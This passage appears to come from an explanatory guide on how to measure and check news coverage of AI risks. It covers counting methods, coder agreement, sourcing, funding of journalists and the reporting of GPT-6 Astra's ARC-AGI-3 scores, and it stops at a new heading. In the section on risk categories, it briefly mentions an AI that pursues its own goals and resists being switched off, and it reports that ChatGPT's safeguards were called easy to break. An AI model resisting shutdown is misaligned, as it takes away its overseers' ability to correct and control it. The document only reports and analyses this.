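The choice of denominator also affects trends. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reports on *AIM*, the website of its incident monitor, that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Similarly, if a newspaper doubles the number of articles it publishes about AI-related harm while tripling its AI coverage, its attention to harm rises by article count but falls as a share of that coverage.

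### How the categories change the answer

The six-country study used almost the same procedure. Allaham and colleagues started with 921,057 web addresses, retrieved 31,252 articles and found statements about negative effects in 12,385 of them. This time they sorted the statements into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

One of these categories, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covered 1,604 of the 7,983 American articles, or 20 percent. The category is broad enough to include AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that doesn't work reliably, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the possible rights of AI systems. An article about a chatbot that gets sums wrong therefore counts the same as one about an AI that resists being switched off. So the 20 percent doesn't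 contradict the other study's finding that existential risk appeared in 6.7 percent of North American articles, and it doesn't mean that American newspapers write about AI safety all the time.

Within this category, left-biased American outlets tended to report that AI was unreliable, for example that ChatGPT's safeguards were crude and easy to break, while right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction. The paper gives only the total for the category, so readers can't tell what share of the 1,604 articles concerned loss of control.

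The category also leaves out some of what people normally count as safety risks. The MIT scheme puts the use of AI to write malware or design a biological weapon under "malicious actors and misuse", along with phone scams and students cheating on essays. That category covered 31 percent of American articles. Neither category shows how often newspapers mention the dangers of advanced AI, and adding the two together would give a worse measure because the total would include the scams and cheating.

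The ranking of environmental harm also depends on how a study groups risks. In the 27-country study, it had its own category and came last, with 1.86 percent. The MIT scheme combines it with job losses, inequality, the concentration of power and weak regulation, and this combined category was the most common in the American sample, with 37 percent. Both studies cover the same period and draw on many of the same kinds of outlet, so a rise in environmental coverage does not explain the difference.

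A category can also group complaints from opposite political camps. "Discrimination and toxicity" appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-biased ones. The left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after facial recognition software flagged her as a suspect. Articles in right-biased outlets included complaints that Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. A high figure for discrimination therefore doesn't mean newspapers are covering the harms that most critics of extinction talk have in mind.

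Anyone who wants to use a count should read its category definitions, which are usually in an appendix. Those in the 27-country paper appear to contain a mistake. The printed instructions for GPT-4o define "existential threats" as risks of unequal access to AI, wording that belongs to the ethics category. The correct definition, which concerns human extinction or the collapse of civilization, appears a few pages later. The six-country paper prints the same mistaken instructions, although its main text says the model used the MIT categories. The mistakes may have been made only in preparing the appendices. In the first study, GPT-4o identified existential statements well enough that either it had the right definition or the category's name was enough. But researchers who want to repeat the work can't be sure which instructions to use.

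### Whether the coders agree, and whether they are right

If two people put the same statement in different categories, the resulting percentages depend on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have at least two people code the same material independently and measure how far they agree. Simple percentage agreement is misleading for a rare risk. Suppose two coders each mark four statements out of 100 as existential but agree on only two of them. Their overall agreement is 96%, even though each rejected half of the statements the other marked as existential.

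Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between the coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example, the coders disagree on 4 percent of the statements. Two people who each marked 4 percent of statements at random would disagree on about 7.7 percent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/7.7, or about 0.48, which is poor.

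The two coders in the 27-country study reached an alpha of 0.97, which is very high for a scheme with 31 detailed categories. The researchers kept revising their definitions as they worked, which may have raised the score. Alpha can't detect a mistake that both coders make, and it applies only to those two people. The six-country paper gives no agreement figure for its 300 hand-coded statements.

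GPT-4o did most of the coding, so the researchers compared its labels with the human ones. In the 27-country study, human coders labeled 38 of the 1,060 statements as existential risk. GPT-4o found 36 of these, so its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 0.95. It also applied the label to 12 statements that the humans had labeled differently. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was therefore 36 out of 48, or 0.75.

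The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for existential risk was 0.84. A model can't get a high F1 by labelling everything as existential, because its precision would be low, or by labelling only the most obvious case, because its recall would be low.

The average F1 was 0.60 in the 27-country study and 0.90 in the six-country one, but these averages are a poor guide to how reliably either study counted any single risk. The lower average gives equal weight to 13 categories with very different scores. Environmental risk scored 1.00, the concentration of power 0.33, and statements with no real harm 0.10, so the average provides little evidence about the accuracy of the existential count. In the six-country study, the safety category scored 1.00 because the model and the humans assigned the same statements to it, but the category is very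 broad and doesn't specifically measure loss of control.

GPT-4o scored 0.10 at recognizing statements that describe no negative effect. The human coders found 97 of these among the 1,060 statements, about 9 percent, and GPT-4o recognized only about 5 of them. Some of the 16,312 articles therefore probably reported no harm. Removing them would raise the shares in the table by an unknown amount, because an article would drop out only if none of its statements described a negative effect.

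### Correcting a count for coding errors

If researchers know how often the coding goes wrong, they can adjust the result. They need the recall and one more figure, specificity, which is the share of articles without the risk that the model correctly leaves unmarked. The observed share consists of the real mentions that the model found plus its false alarms:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

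Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that recall is 0.80 and specificity is 0.97. The observed 7.24 percent then becomes (0.0724 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.0424 / 0.77, or 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 articles, 55 actually mention existential risk, and the model correctly flags 44 of them. It also wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 945, or about 28 articles, which brings the observed total to about 72.

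The assumed recall is too low, since GPT-4o achieved 0.95. Allaham and colleagues don't report specificity, but their other figures imply it. The model gave 12 false alarms among the 1,022 statements that the humans had not marked as existential, so its specificity was about 0.988.

| Recall | Specificity | Origin of the values | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | Both assumed | 5.5% |
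| 0.95 | 0.97 | Recall from the paper, specificity assumed | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | Both from the paper's check on statements | 6.4% |

Better recall lowers the corrected share. If the model misses fewer real mentions, there are fewer to add back, while the false alarms still have to be subtracted.

The last row uses no assumed values, but it is probably not the best estimate because the check was on single statements, while the 7.24 percent refers to whole articles. In an article with three statements, the model has three chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors are independent, a specificity of 0.988 per statement becomes about 0.964 per article, close to the assumed 0.97. On that reasoning, the true share is nearer to 4 or 5 percent.

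Human coders, however, marked 3.6 percent of their random sample as existential, close to the 3.5 percent that GPT-4o marked in the full set. If the sample was typical, the model's total was about right and the 7.24 percent figure needs little correction. But the published figures rest on only 38 existential statements and 12 false alarms, so they are compatible with a corrected figure anywhere from roughly 4 to 8 percent.

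Specificity matters far more for rare risks than for common ones. If specificity were 0.93 and recall 0.95, the existential share would fall from 7.24 to 0.3 percent, because nearly all the mentions would be false alarms. The societal share would fall only from 50.6 to 49.5 percent. A researcher counting mentions of extinction should therefore hand-check all 1,181 articles the model marked, which is feasible, and a large sample of those it did not.

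### What the counts leave out

Both studies failed to download most of their articles. The six-country study retrieved only 17.5 percent of the addresses on its final list. Its sample does include some paywalled newspapers, with 503 articles from the Washington Post, 366 from the New York Times and 191 from the Times of London. But the Wall Street Journal is not among the leading American outlets in the sample, and the Financial Times, which published Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", is not among the leading British ones. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC together supply 30 percent of the American articles. If business outlets write about extinction less than general newspapers do, the American figures are too low. Separate figures for each outlet would show whether business outlets do write about it less.

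The download problem also makes comparisons between countries doubtful. Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their six countries for every category except privacy and security. But 71 percent of the Israeli articles came from the Jerusalem Post and 72 percent of the South African ones from the Daily Maverick, so a difference between those two countries in this sample may mostly reflect a difference between the two newspapers.

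Both studies include only articles in English, so they miss the Hindi press in India and the Hebrew press in Israel, and their European results depend heavily on British and Irish outlets. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) shows that counting in other languages is possible. It draws on 498 Danish articles coded by hand, but it covers how Danish companies use AI, so it can't be used to measure how often Danish news mentions AI risks.

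The count gives a one-sentence mention of a risk the same weight as a whole article about it. A 2,000-word article on loss of control adds one to the total, and so does a 2,000-word article on AI in banking with one line about extinction at the end. An article that ridicules the idea of extinction may also add one, because GPT-4o only had to list the harms described, not assess whether the writer took them seriously. A better count would record where in the article the mention appeared, how long it was, and whether the writer endorsed, reported or dismissed the concern.

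Neither study counts the articles in which a risk was relevant, so low prevalence is weak evidence of omission. A reporter covering a town council's new parking chatbot has no reason to discuss human extinction, but the article counts toward the total just as one on a powerful new model does. Suppose that a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles on AI in a year, that 100 of them concern the most advanced models, and that 30 of those 100, but none of the others, mention loss of control. The prevalence is 3 percent, even though the newspaper mentioned the risk in 30 percent of the articles where it was clearly relevant. To measure omission, a researcher would first select the articles where the risk was relevant, such as those on models whose makers had published test results about it, and then count how many mentioned it.

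Allaham and colleagues compare their results with the papers in the MIT repository. Misuse by malicious actors appears in 71 percent of those papers, ranking third there and second in the news sample. The percentages are not comparable, because people who classify AI risks try to list them all, while reporters do not. The ranks are more informative, but they differ by only one place.

Piper and Pearman show why it helps to compare AI coverage with other news. They estimate that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, against 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8 percent, so the regional difference does not by itself show that North American journalists are unusually gloomy about AI. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary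 message, but that gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for tone. A rise in articles about AI-related fraud could likewise reflect a newspaper's growing interest in fraud generally.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published the share of AI news articles from 2025 or 2026 that mention existential risk, or safety risks more broadly. *The Many Morals of AI* came out this month, but it covers articles only up to 9 September 2024, and it measures moral messages such as caution and innovation rather than particular risks.

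Several newer projects come close to counting how often the press mentions a risk. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses the themes and tone of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Headlines are easy to collect and free of paywalls, but counting them misses any risk mentioned only in the body of an article.

The media-analysis company CARMA studied 12,000 articles from 2025, taken from 500 outlets in 37 markets. Its published results cover tone and the attention each company receives. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that 57 percent of the coverage was optimistic. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI had 22 percent of company-level coverage and its more safety-focused competitor Anthropic 4 percent. Anthropic's share doesn't measure how much newspapers covered safety, because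 articles about the dangers of AI may not name the company and articles that name it may be about other subjects. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) extends the work to 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. CARMA sells media analysis to businesses, which may explain why it measures reputation more closely than risk.

The incident monitor is the most up-to-date source. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups reports of the same event. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the results into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some have gained share while others have declined or risen and then fallen. These are shares of reported incidents and hazards, so a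 theme's share can fall because another theme grew, even if the number of articles about it did not fall.

The figure of 7.24 percent predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the widespread coverage of extinction that September, so it is out of date as a description of current coverage. The share may have risen a great deal since. A researcher could check by repeating the 27-country study on newer articles with the same keywords, outlets, categories and language model. Changing any of these could make the share appear to rise or fall even if coverage had stayed the same.

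## Checking who is quoted and who pays for the reporting

A new count could show whether newspapers mention extinction more or less often than they did in 2024, but not why. Part of the reason may be whom reporters talk to. Suppose a company announces an AI model at nine and a reporter has to file her article by noon. She reads the press release, then interviews the product manager about what the model can do, a customer about the hours it saves, and a stock analyst about the company's revenue. She doesn't ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and none of the three works on that subject, so her article leaves out the risk without anyone having decided to leave it out.

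If reporters treat hundreds of launches the same way, these ordinary limits add up to bias, even though no one intended it.

Companies seem to play a large part in AI reporting. Besides the 2018 British study, Nielsen cites Canadian research in which news media treated AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices. According to *AI hype in journalism*, reporters relied on government officials when they wrote about "automation" but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual term. Soft coverage isn't limited to AI. The same work found that about 11 percent of reporting on the metaverse, the virtual worlds that companies promoted in the early 2020s, was critical.

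### Who spoke in three American newspapers

The most detailed evidence on sources comes from *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of 208 articles published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Of these, 60 came from the New York Times, 48 from the Washington Post and 100 from the Wall Street Journal. Every article dealt with AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded whether each one stressed AI's benefits or its costs, which included risks, difficulties and failures. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha.

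Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. In the rest, neither dominated or neither appeared.

The coders also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product or project under discussion. Such an invested source is often a company executive, but may also be a university researcher describing a tool she is building, who may hope for funding or be attached to her work. A reporter who quotes an executive and then the professor who helped develop the product has therefore quoted two invested sources, even though the article appears to include an independent expert.

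| Sources quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| Only other sources, or no sources | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% | 17.1% |
| All articles | 208 | 45.7% | 37.0% | 17.3% |

Four out of five articles quoted at least one invested source. Of the articles that quoted only invested sources, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent (5 of 41) of those that quoted no invested source.

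Coverage also varied with the occupation of the people quoted. Benefits dominated in 51 percent of articles quoting people from business, 43 percent of those quoting experts outside companies, 31 percent of those quoting former employees of AI companies, and 14 percent of those quoting politicians or officials. These groups overlap because one article can quote several kinds of people. Only 8 of the 208 articles quoted activists, and 7 of those stressed costs.

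The newspapers differed almost as much as the sources. Costs dominated in 50 percent of Washington Post articles and benefits in 29 percent. The New York Times had 43 percent for costs and 38 percent for benefits, while the Wall Street Journal had 27 percent for costs and 58 percent for benefits. The Journal supplied nearly half of the sample, so it strongly affects the overall result. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40.

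Safety risks hardly came up. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and 5 of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, although both had been prominent in the wider debate about AI. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and writers who used them tended to criticize them as unrealistic. About 9 percent of articles mentioned unforeseen risks or the idea of AI as a runaway train, a category that could include some worries about loss of control. By far the most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of articles, was that AI had shortcomings or did not work well enough.

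The sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures don't describe current coverage. Vicsek and colleagues believe that later reporting gave more space to catastrophic predictions. Their findings on sources may have held up better, because the routine of covering a product launch hasn't changed much, but someone would have to repeat the study to check.

### Whether company sources make an article favourable

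An article's subject could explain both whether it quotes the company and whether it is favourable, so the gap between 71 and 12 percent does not show that quoting a company makes an article favourable. A reporter covering a product launch has something new that works to write about, and the company is eager to discuss it, whereas in a story about a lawsuit over wrongful arrests, the company declines to comment and the reporter has a victim to interview.

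An invented example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose 70 percent of articles on product launches are favourable, compared with 20 percent of articles on policy disputes, no matter whom the reporter quotes.

| Subject | Sources quoted | Articles | Favourable articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product launches | Only the company | 40 | 28 |
| Product launches | Other people as well | 10 | 7 |
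| Policy disputes | Only the company | 5 | 1 |
| Policy disputes | Other people as well | 45 | 9 |

Within each subject, articles that quote only the company are just as likely to be favourable as the others. But across all subjects, 29 of the 45 articles that quote only the company are favourable (64 percent), against 16 of the other 55 (29 percent). Someone who saw only those totals would wrongly conclude that quoting only the company more than doubled the chance of a favourable article.

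The type of article matters as well. The sample included opinion pieces, such as a Washington Post piece in which the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticized exaggerated claims about AI. A columnist often starts from a complaint and interviews nobody. The 41 articles without an invested source include those that quoted no one, so the contrast in the table may partly reflect the difference between columns and news reports. A reporter who already plans a critical article may also look for critics, in which case the planned tone determines who is quoted.

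Other details in the study suggest that sources do have some influence. The most grandiose claims about AI usually took up one or two sentences connected to someone invested in the product, so they probably would not have appeared without that person's comments. Articles that quoted only invested sources were also almost four times as likely to say that AI would get better as articles that quoted only other people.

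Reporters can resist this influence. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only invested sources, 38 percent still stressed costs, because the journalists supplied the objections themselves. At the Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7 percent. These percentages rest on 11 articles across all three newspapers, so the difference could easily be smaller or larger in a bigger sample.

A better test would compare how newspapers that quoted only the company and those that also quoted outsiders covered the same product launch. Vicsek and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could at least check whether the gap remains within each newspaper and after removing opinion pieces.

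Even if quoting outsiders makes coverage more critical, the coverage won't necessarily mention safety risks. Someone who thinks AI works badly has little reason to warn that it will escape human control. Gebru and Mitchell, for example, asked the press to hold companies to account and not to fall for claims of "über-intelligence". But some of the executives who gain most from AI have signed public warnings about extinction, so quoting a source with a stake in AI can add that risk to an article that would otherwise omit it.

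A reader checking for omissions should consider what each quoted person knows as well as what they stand to gain. In a report on whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, a biologist who studies dangerous viruses is a more useful source than a third independent economist. Current employees may know most about a model's dangers, but their employers may limit what they can say.

### How coverage can be mostly positive and mostly critical

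Researchers who study the tone of AI news often seem to contradict each other. Saba Rebecca Brause and others, whose review of 30 studies Nielsen cites, found that most of the research reported coverage that evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies' *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* gives a similar account of earlier research. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen found more critical coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil.

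The dates explain some of this. Brause's review came out in 2023, so the research it covers could include little about ChatGPT. Magalhães and Smit looked at articles from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the public warnings of spring 2023 and ten months of reporting after ChatGPT's release. All three newspapers they studied compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

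The choice of outlets also affects how positive coverage of AI appears. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026), three journalists read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. They coded 47 percent as positive, 32 percent as neutral and 21 percent as negative. In trade publications, 54 percent of articles were positive and 11 percent negative. National news media were almost evenly split, with 38 percent positive and 34 percent negative, and local newspapers had no negative articles. A researcher who collected only trade publications would therefore report more enthusiasm than one who collected only national news.

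An article's subject also affects its tone. In the Danish sample, 72 percent of articles about costs and productivity were positive, while articles about regulation tended to be negative. *The Many Morals of AI* found a similar pattern in North America, where coverage was most negative when it involved politics and generally more positive for health care, computer chips, retail or finance. A study that relies heavily on business pages will therefore find more optimism than one that relies on political news.

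"Negative" can also mean nearly opposite things. Vestergaard and colleagues coded the headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as negative. Of the 27 articles they categorized as being about companies that use little or no AI, 78 percent were negative. That is about 21 articles, or a fifth of all the negative ones. Many of them portrayed such companies as slow or falling behind because they had too little AI. Counting these together with articles about AI's dangers overstates how much worry about AI there was in the coverage.

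Two people can also read the tone of the same article differently. In its first trial, the Danish team used a five-point scale, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and all three raters agreed on only 25 percent of the articles. Reducing the scale to three points helped. The team also judged tone by the headline and subheading alone, so a cheerful headline above several paragraphs of warnings would count as positive.

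Only about a third of North American AI articles were negative, but that was more than twice the share in the other regions studied. Both "mostly not negative" and "unusually negative" are therefore accurate descriptions of North American coverage. Vicsek and colleagues present similar results within one study. Benefits outnumbered costs overall, but the researchers describe the coverage as cautious because two of the three newspapers stressed costs more often and grand promises were rare.

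An article can describe AI as dangerous and never mention that governments or companies could decide not to build it. Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers presented AI's arrival as unavoidable while treating its consequences as uncertain. In the University of Manchester summary, Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more room to people who want to resist the technology. An editor may reasonably believe, though, that a halt is too unlikely to discuss in every report.

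The Danish researchers suspect that their results reflect journalists' sources, mainly executives and experts with a motive to promote the technology. But they did not count the sources, so their study can't confirm what Vicsek and colleagues found. The foundation Industriens Fond supports the programme they worked for, and one of the questions it set was how coverage of companies' use of AI could improve.

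### Donors who pay for AI reporting

Foundations also pay for reporting. The best-known example in AI is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Its fellowship trains mostly early-career journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months, with a stipend that Tarbell says is up to $70,000. Host newsrooms have included Bloomberg, the Guardian, TIME and NBC News. Tarbell also publishes Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, and gives grants to freelancers and staff reporters. By September 2025 it had arranged 25 placements and funded more than 25 reporting projects.

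Tarbell is open about wanting more coverage of certain risks. In its fundraising text, it names AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of control and mass unemployment, and says it wants reporting on AI to be at least as urgent as reporting on climate change. Tarbell's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* describes grants for work on current and future harms, on what happens inside AI companies, and on lobbying. The range of topics has since grown. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) gives six areas for that summer's grants, including AI's effects on work and developments in China, with awards of up to $20,000.

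Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the center's donors, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. All three have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

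*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how those links became a public dispute in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to nonprofit groups that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the report's author was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the report, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a note about the connection. OpenAI objected to the funding, not to the reporting itself. It had a fair point about disclosure, because readers needed to know about the donor from the start, but the connection doesn't make the report false.

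Tarbell's main safeguard is a rule that neither it nor its donors influence what fellows write. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the Verge's parent company said fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani notes that some fellows' articles have been positive about AI and others have criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thinks editors should be wary of reporters whose salaries come from an outside group with a point of view. Semafor, where he is media editor, briefly had a fellow but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work.

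The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* goes further, saying that donors are paying for stories that amplify their concerns. The conservative outlet reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It did not compare them with other reporters' articles on AI. Many journalists were writing about chatbots and regulation that year, so the finding doesn't show that the fellowship changed anything.

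The Examiner's examples also weaken part of its charge. They include eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Most of these are present harms, which critics of extinction talk usually want the press to cover more. If donors were trying to fill newspapers with stories about human extinction, fewer of the examples would probably be about present harms.

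The safeguards leave a gap. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But in its call for the 2025 fellowship, posted on a forum for effective altruists, Tarbell described ideal applicants as people who wanted a career in journalism and were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It added that people who wanted to reduce such risks were neglecting journalism as a career. For the 2026 fellowship, Tarbell asked instead for people thinking deeply about the implications of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a vast scale.

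Even if a rule bars donors from directing coverage, the choice of reporters still affects it. A reporter who already worries about loss of control may propose articles on it without any donor asking her to. Her articles could correct an omission or tilt the newsroom's coverage, depending on what it published before. Hashim plausibly argues that many stories would go uncovered without this funding. The Examiner inadvertently supports this point by noting that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

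Neither side has published a measurement of the effect on content. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that its journalists asked better questions and made fewer factual errors than those he usually dealt with, but he was recommending a donation and judging from his own interviews. A proper test would compare fellows' articles on AI with those their newsroom colleagues wrote in the same months, recording the risks mentioned, the people quoted and the number of corrections. It would also compare each newsroom's total coverage before and after the fellow arrived, since a fellow might write articles that a colleague would otherwise have written.

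### Industry campaigns and ownership

People in the AI industry have spent more on political messages than Tarbell has on journalism. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network planned to support AI-friendly politicians through donations and digital advertising. Tarbell was trying to raise $6.4 million to grow in 2026.

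Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) cites a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz into Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, says Build American AI used vendors to reach influencers with left-of-centre audiences and spread its views through undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. If so, viewers may have mistaken paid messages for the influencers' own opinions.

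Who paid for it is in dispute. Tech Oversight's headline names OpenAI, but Obsolete, a newsletter, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to WIRED that the company had no affiliation with either group and had given them no money or other support. In a separate statement, Tech Oversight Project says that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of the $75 million that Leading the Future had raised. Both claims can be true if the couple gave their own money. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that the company's account omits its executive Chris Lehane's role in advising on the network's creation. Transformer has its own stake, since its publisher, Tarbell, cites investigations of Leading the Future as a reason for donors to support AI journalism.

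These campaigns don't directly change what newspapers print, but they could affect coverage if reporters treat paid posts as evidence of public opinion or quote politicians who repeat the campaigns' arguments. A researcher who counts mentions of AI risk on social media should try to separate paid posts from ordinary ones, which is hard when influencers don't disclose the payment. Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaigns affect news articles.

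An AI company or its leaders can influence coverage more directly through ownership. In March 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI bought the social network X, where many people read and discuss AI news. A network's owner can control which posts spread, and so could make a risk less visible without changing any articles, though this is not evidence that xAI has done so.

A newspaper's owner may also have money in AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which develops and sells AI, bought the Washington Post in 2013. He owned it throughout the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, and its coverage that year was the most critical among the three newspapers. This counts against the idea that such owners always get favourable coverage. It doesn't prove that Bezos had no influence, because nobody knows how critical the newspaper would have been under another owner, and an owner's approach can change.

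News organizations also have a stake in AI because they use it. *AI hype in journalism* reports that people in newsrooms have used enthusiasm about AI to win funding and status, and that the Associated Press relabelled existing automation projects as AI. An editor who has just asked the board to fund AI projects may be less willing to publish an article about such projects going badly.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

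Many publishers now have legal or financial ties to the companies their reporters cover. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to build their AI systems. In May 2025 it agreed to license its content to Amazon for use in AI. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and the Washington Post announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2025. All three newspapers in the 2021–22 sample acquired such ties after the sample was collected.

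Vicsek and colleagues found that the Wall Street Journal wrote more favourably about AI than the New York Times in 2021 and 2022, before the News Corp deal and the New York Times lawsuit. Finding the same difference today would therefore not show that newspapers go easy on companies that pay them or are harsh on companies they are suing. The Journal's interest in business is a simpler explanation.

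A better test would follow the same newspapers over time. Suppose the share of AI articles stressing harms falls from 40 to 30 percent at newspapers that sign deals with AI companies, and from 45 to 37 percent at newspapers that don't. Because coverage became more favourable in both groups, the deals would account for about 2 points of the 10-point fall. A researcher could also compare a newspaper's coverage of its partner with its coverage of the partner's competitors. If a newspaper stopped reporting OpenAI's safety failures after signing a deal with the company but kept reporting Anthropic's, that would be much stronger evidence of the deal's influence than a general change of tone.

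It isn't known whether these deals and lawsuits have changed coverage of AI risks, and any effect may vary by topic. A publisher in a copyright case has a clear reason to run more articles about copyright, but little reason to write more about loss of control. Its coverage could become harsher towards AI companies without mentioning safety risks more often.

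## Checking how reports present AI progress and timelines

Readers can check a report on AI progress more easily than they can detect an owner's influence on a newspaper, because the company or the testers have usually published the test results. They can check which ability the test measured, who ran it and under which conditions, what the model failed at, and whether the reporter mentioned dangers that the company disclosed in the same release.

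Readers can apply all of these checks to OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published a system card, which describes the model's dangers and safeguards, and an announcement with a long table of test scores. The creators of one of the tests published their own results the same day.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve every game. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

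The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that controls a model's memory and access to tools. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

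ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7 percent at maximum effort without those features. The higher score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

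The score a reporter should use depends on the claim. The lower score suits comparisons between Astra and other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, scored 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, so Astra scored about eight times as high under the same conditions. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use the same features.

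The lower score matters more for the claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. But even a perfect score there would not prove that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

A third figure in the coverage is that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed each level. Leaving out those who gave up makes the result more impressive. But the 96 percent figure comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 percent, so an article that pairs it with the 99.9 percent score has combined results from two runs.

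### How outlets reported the scores

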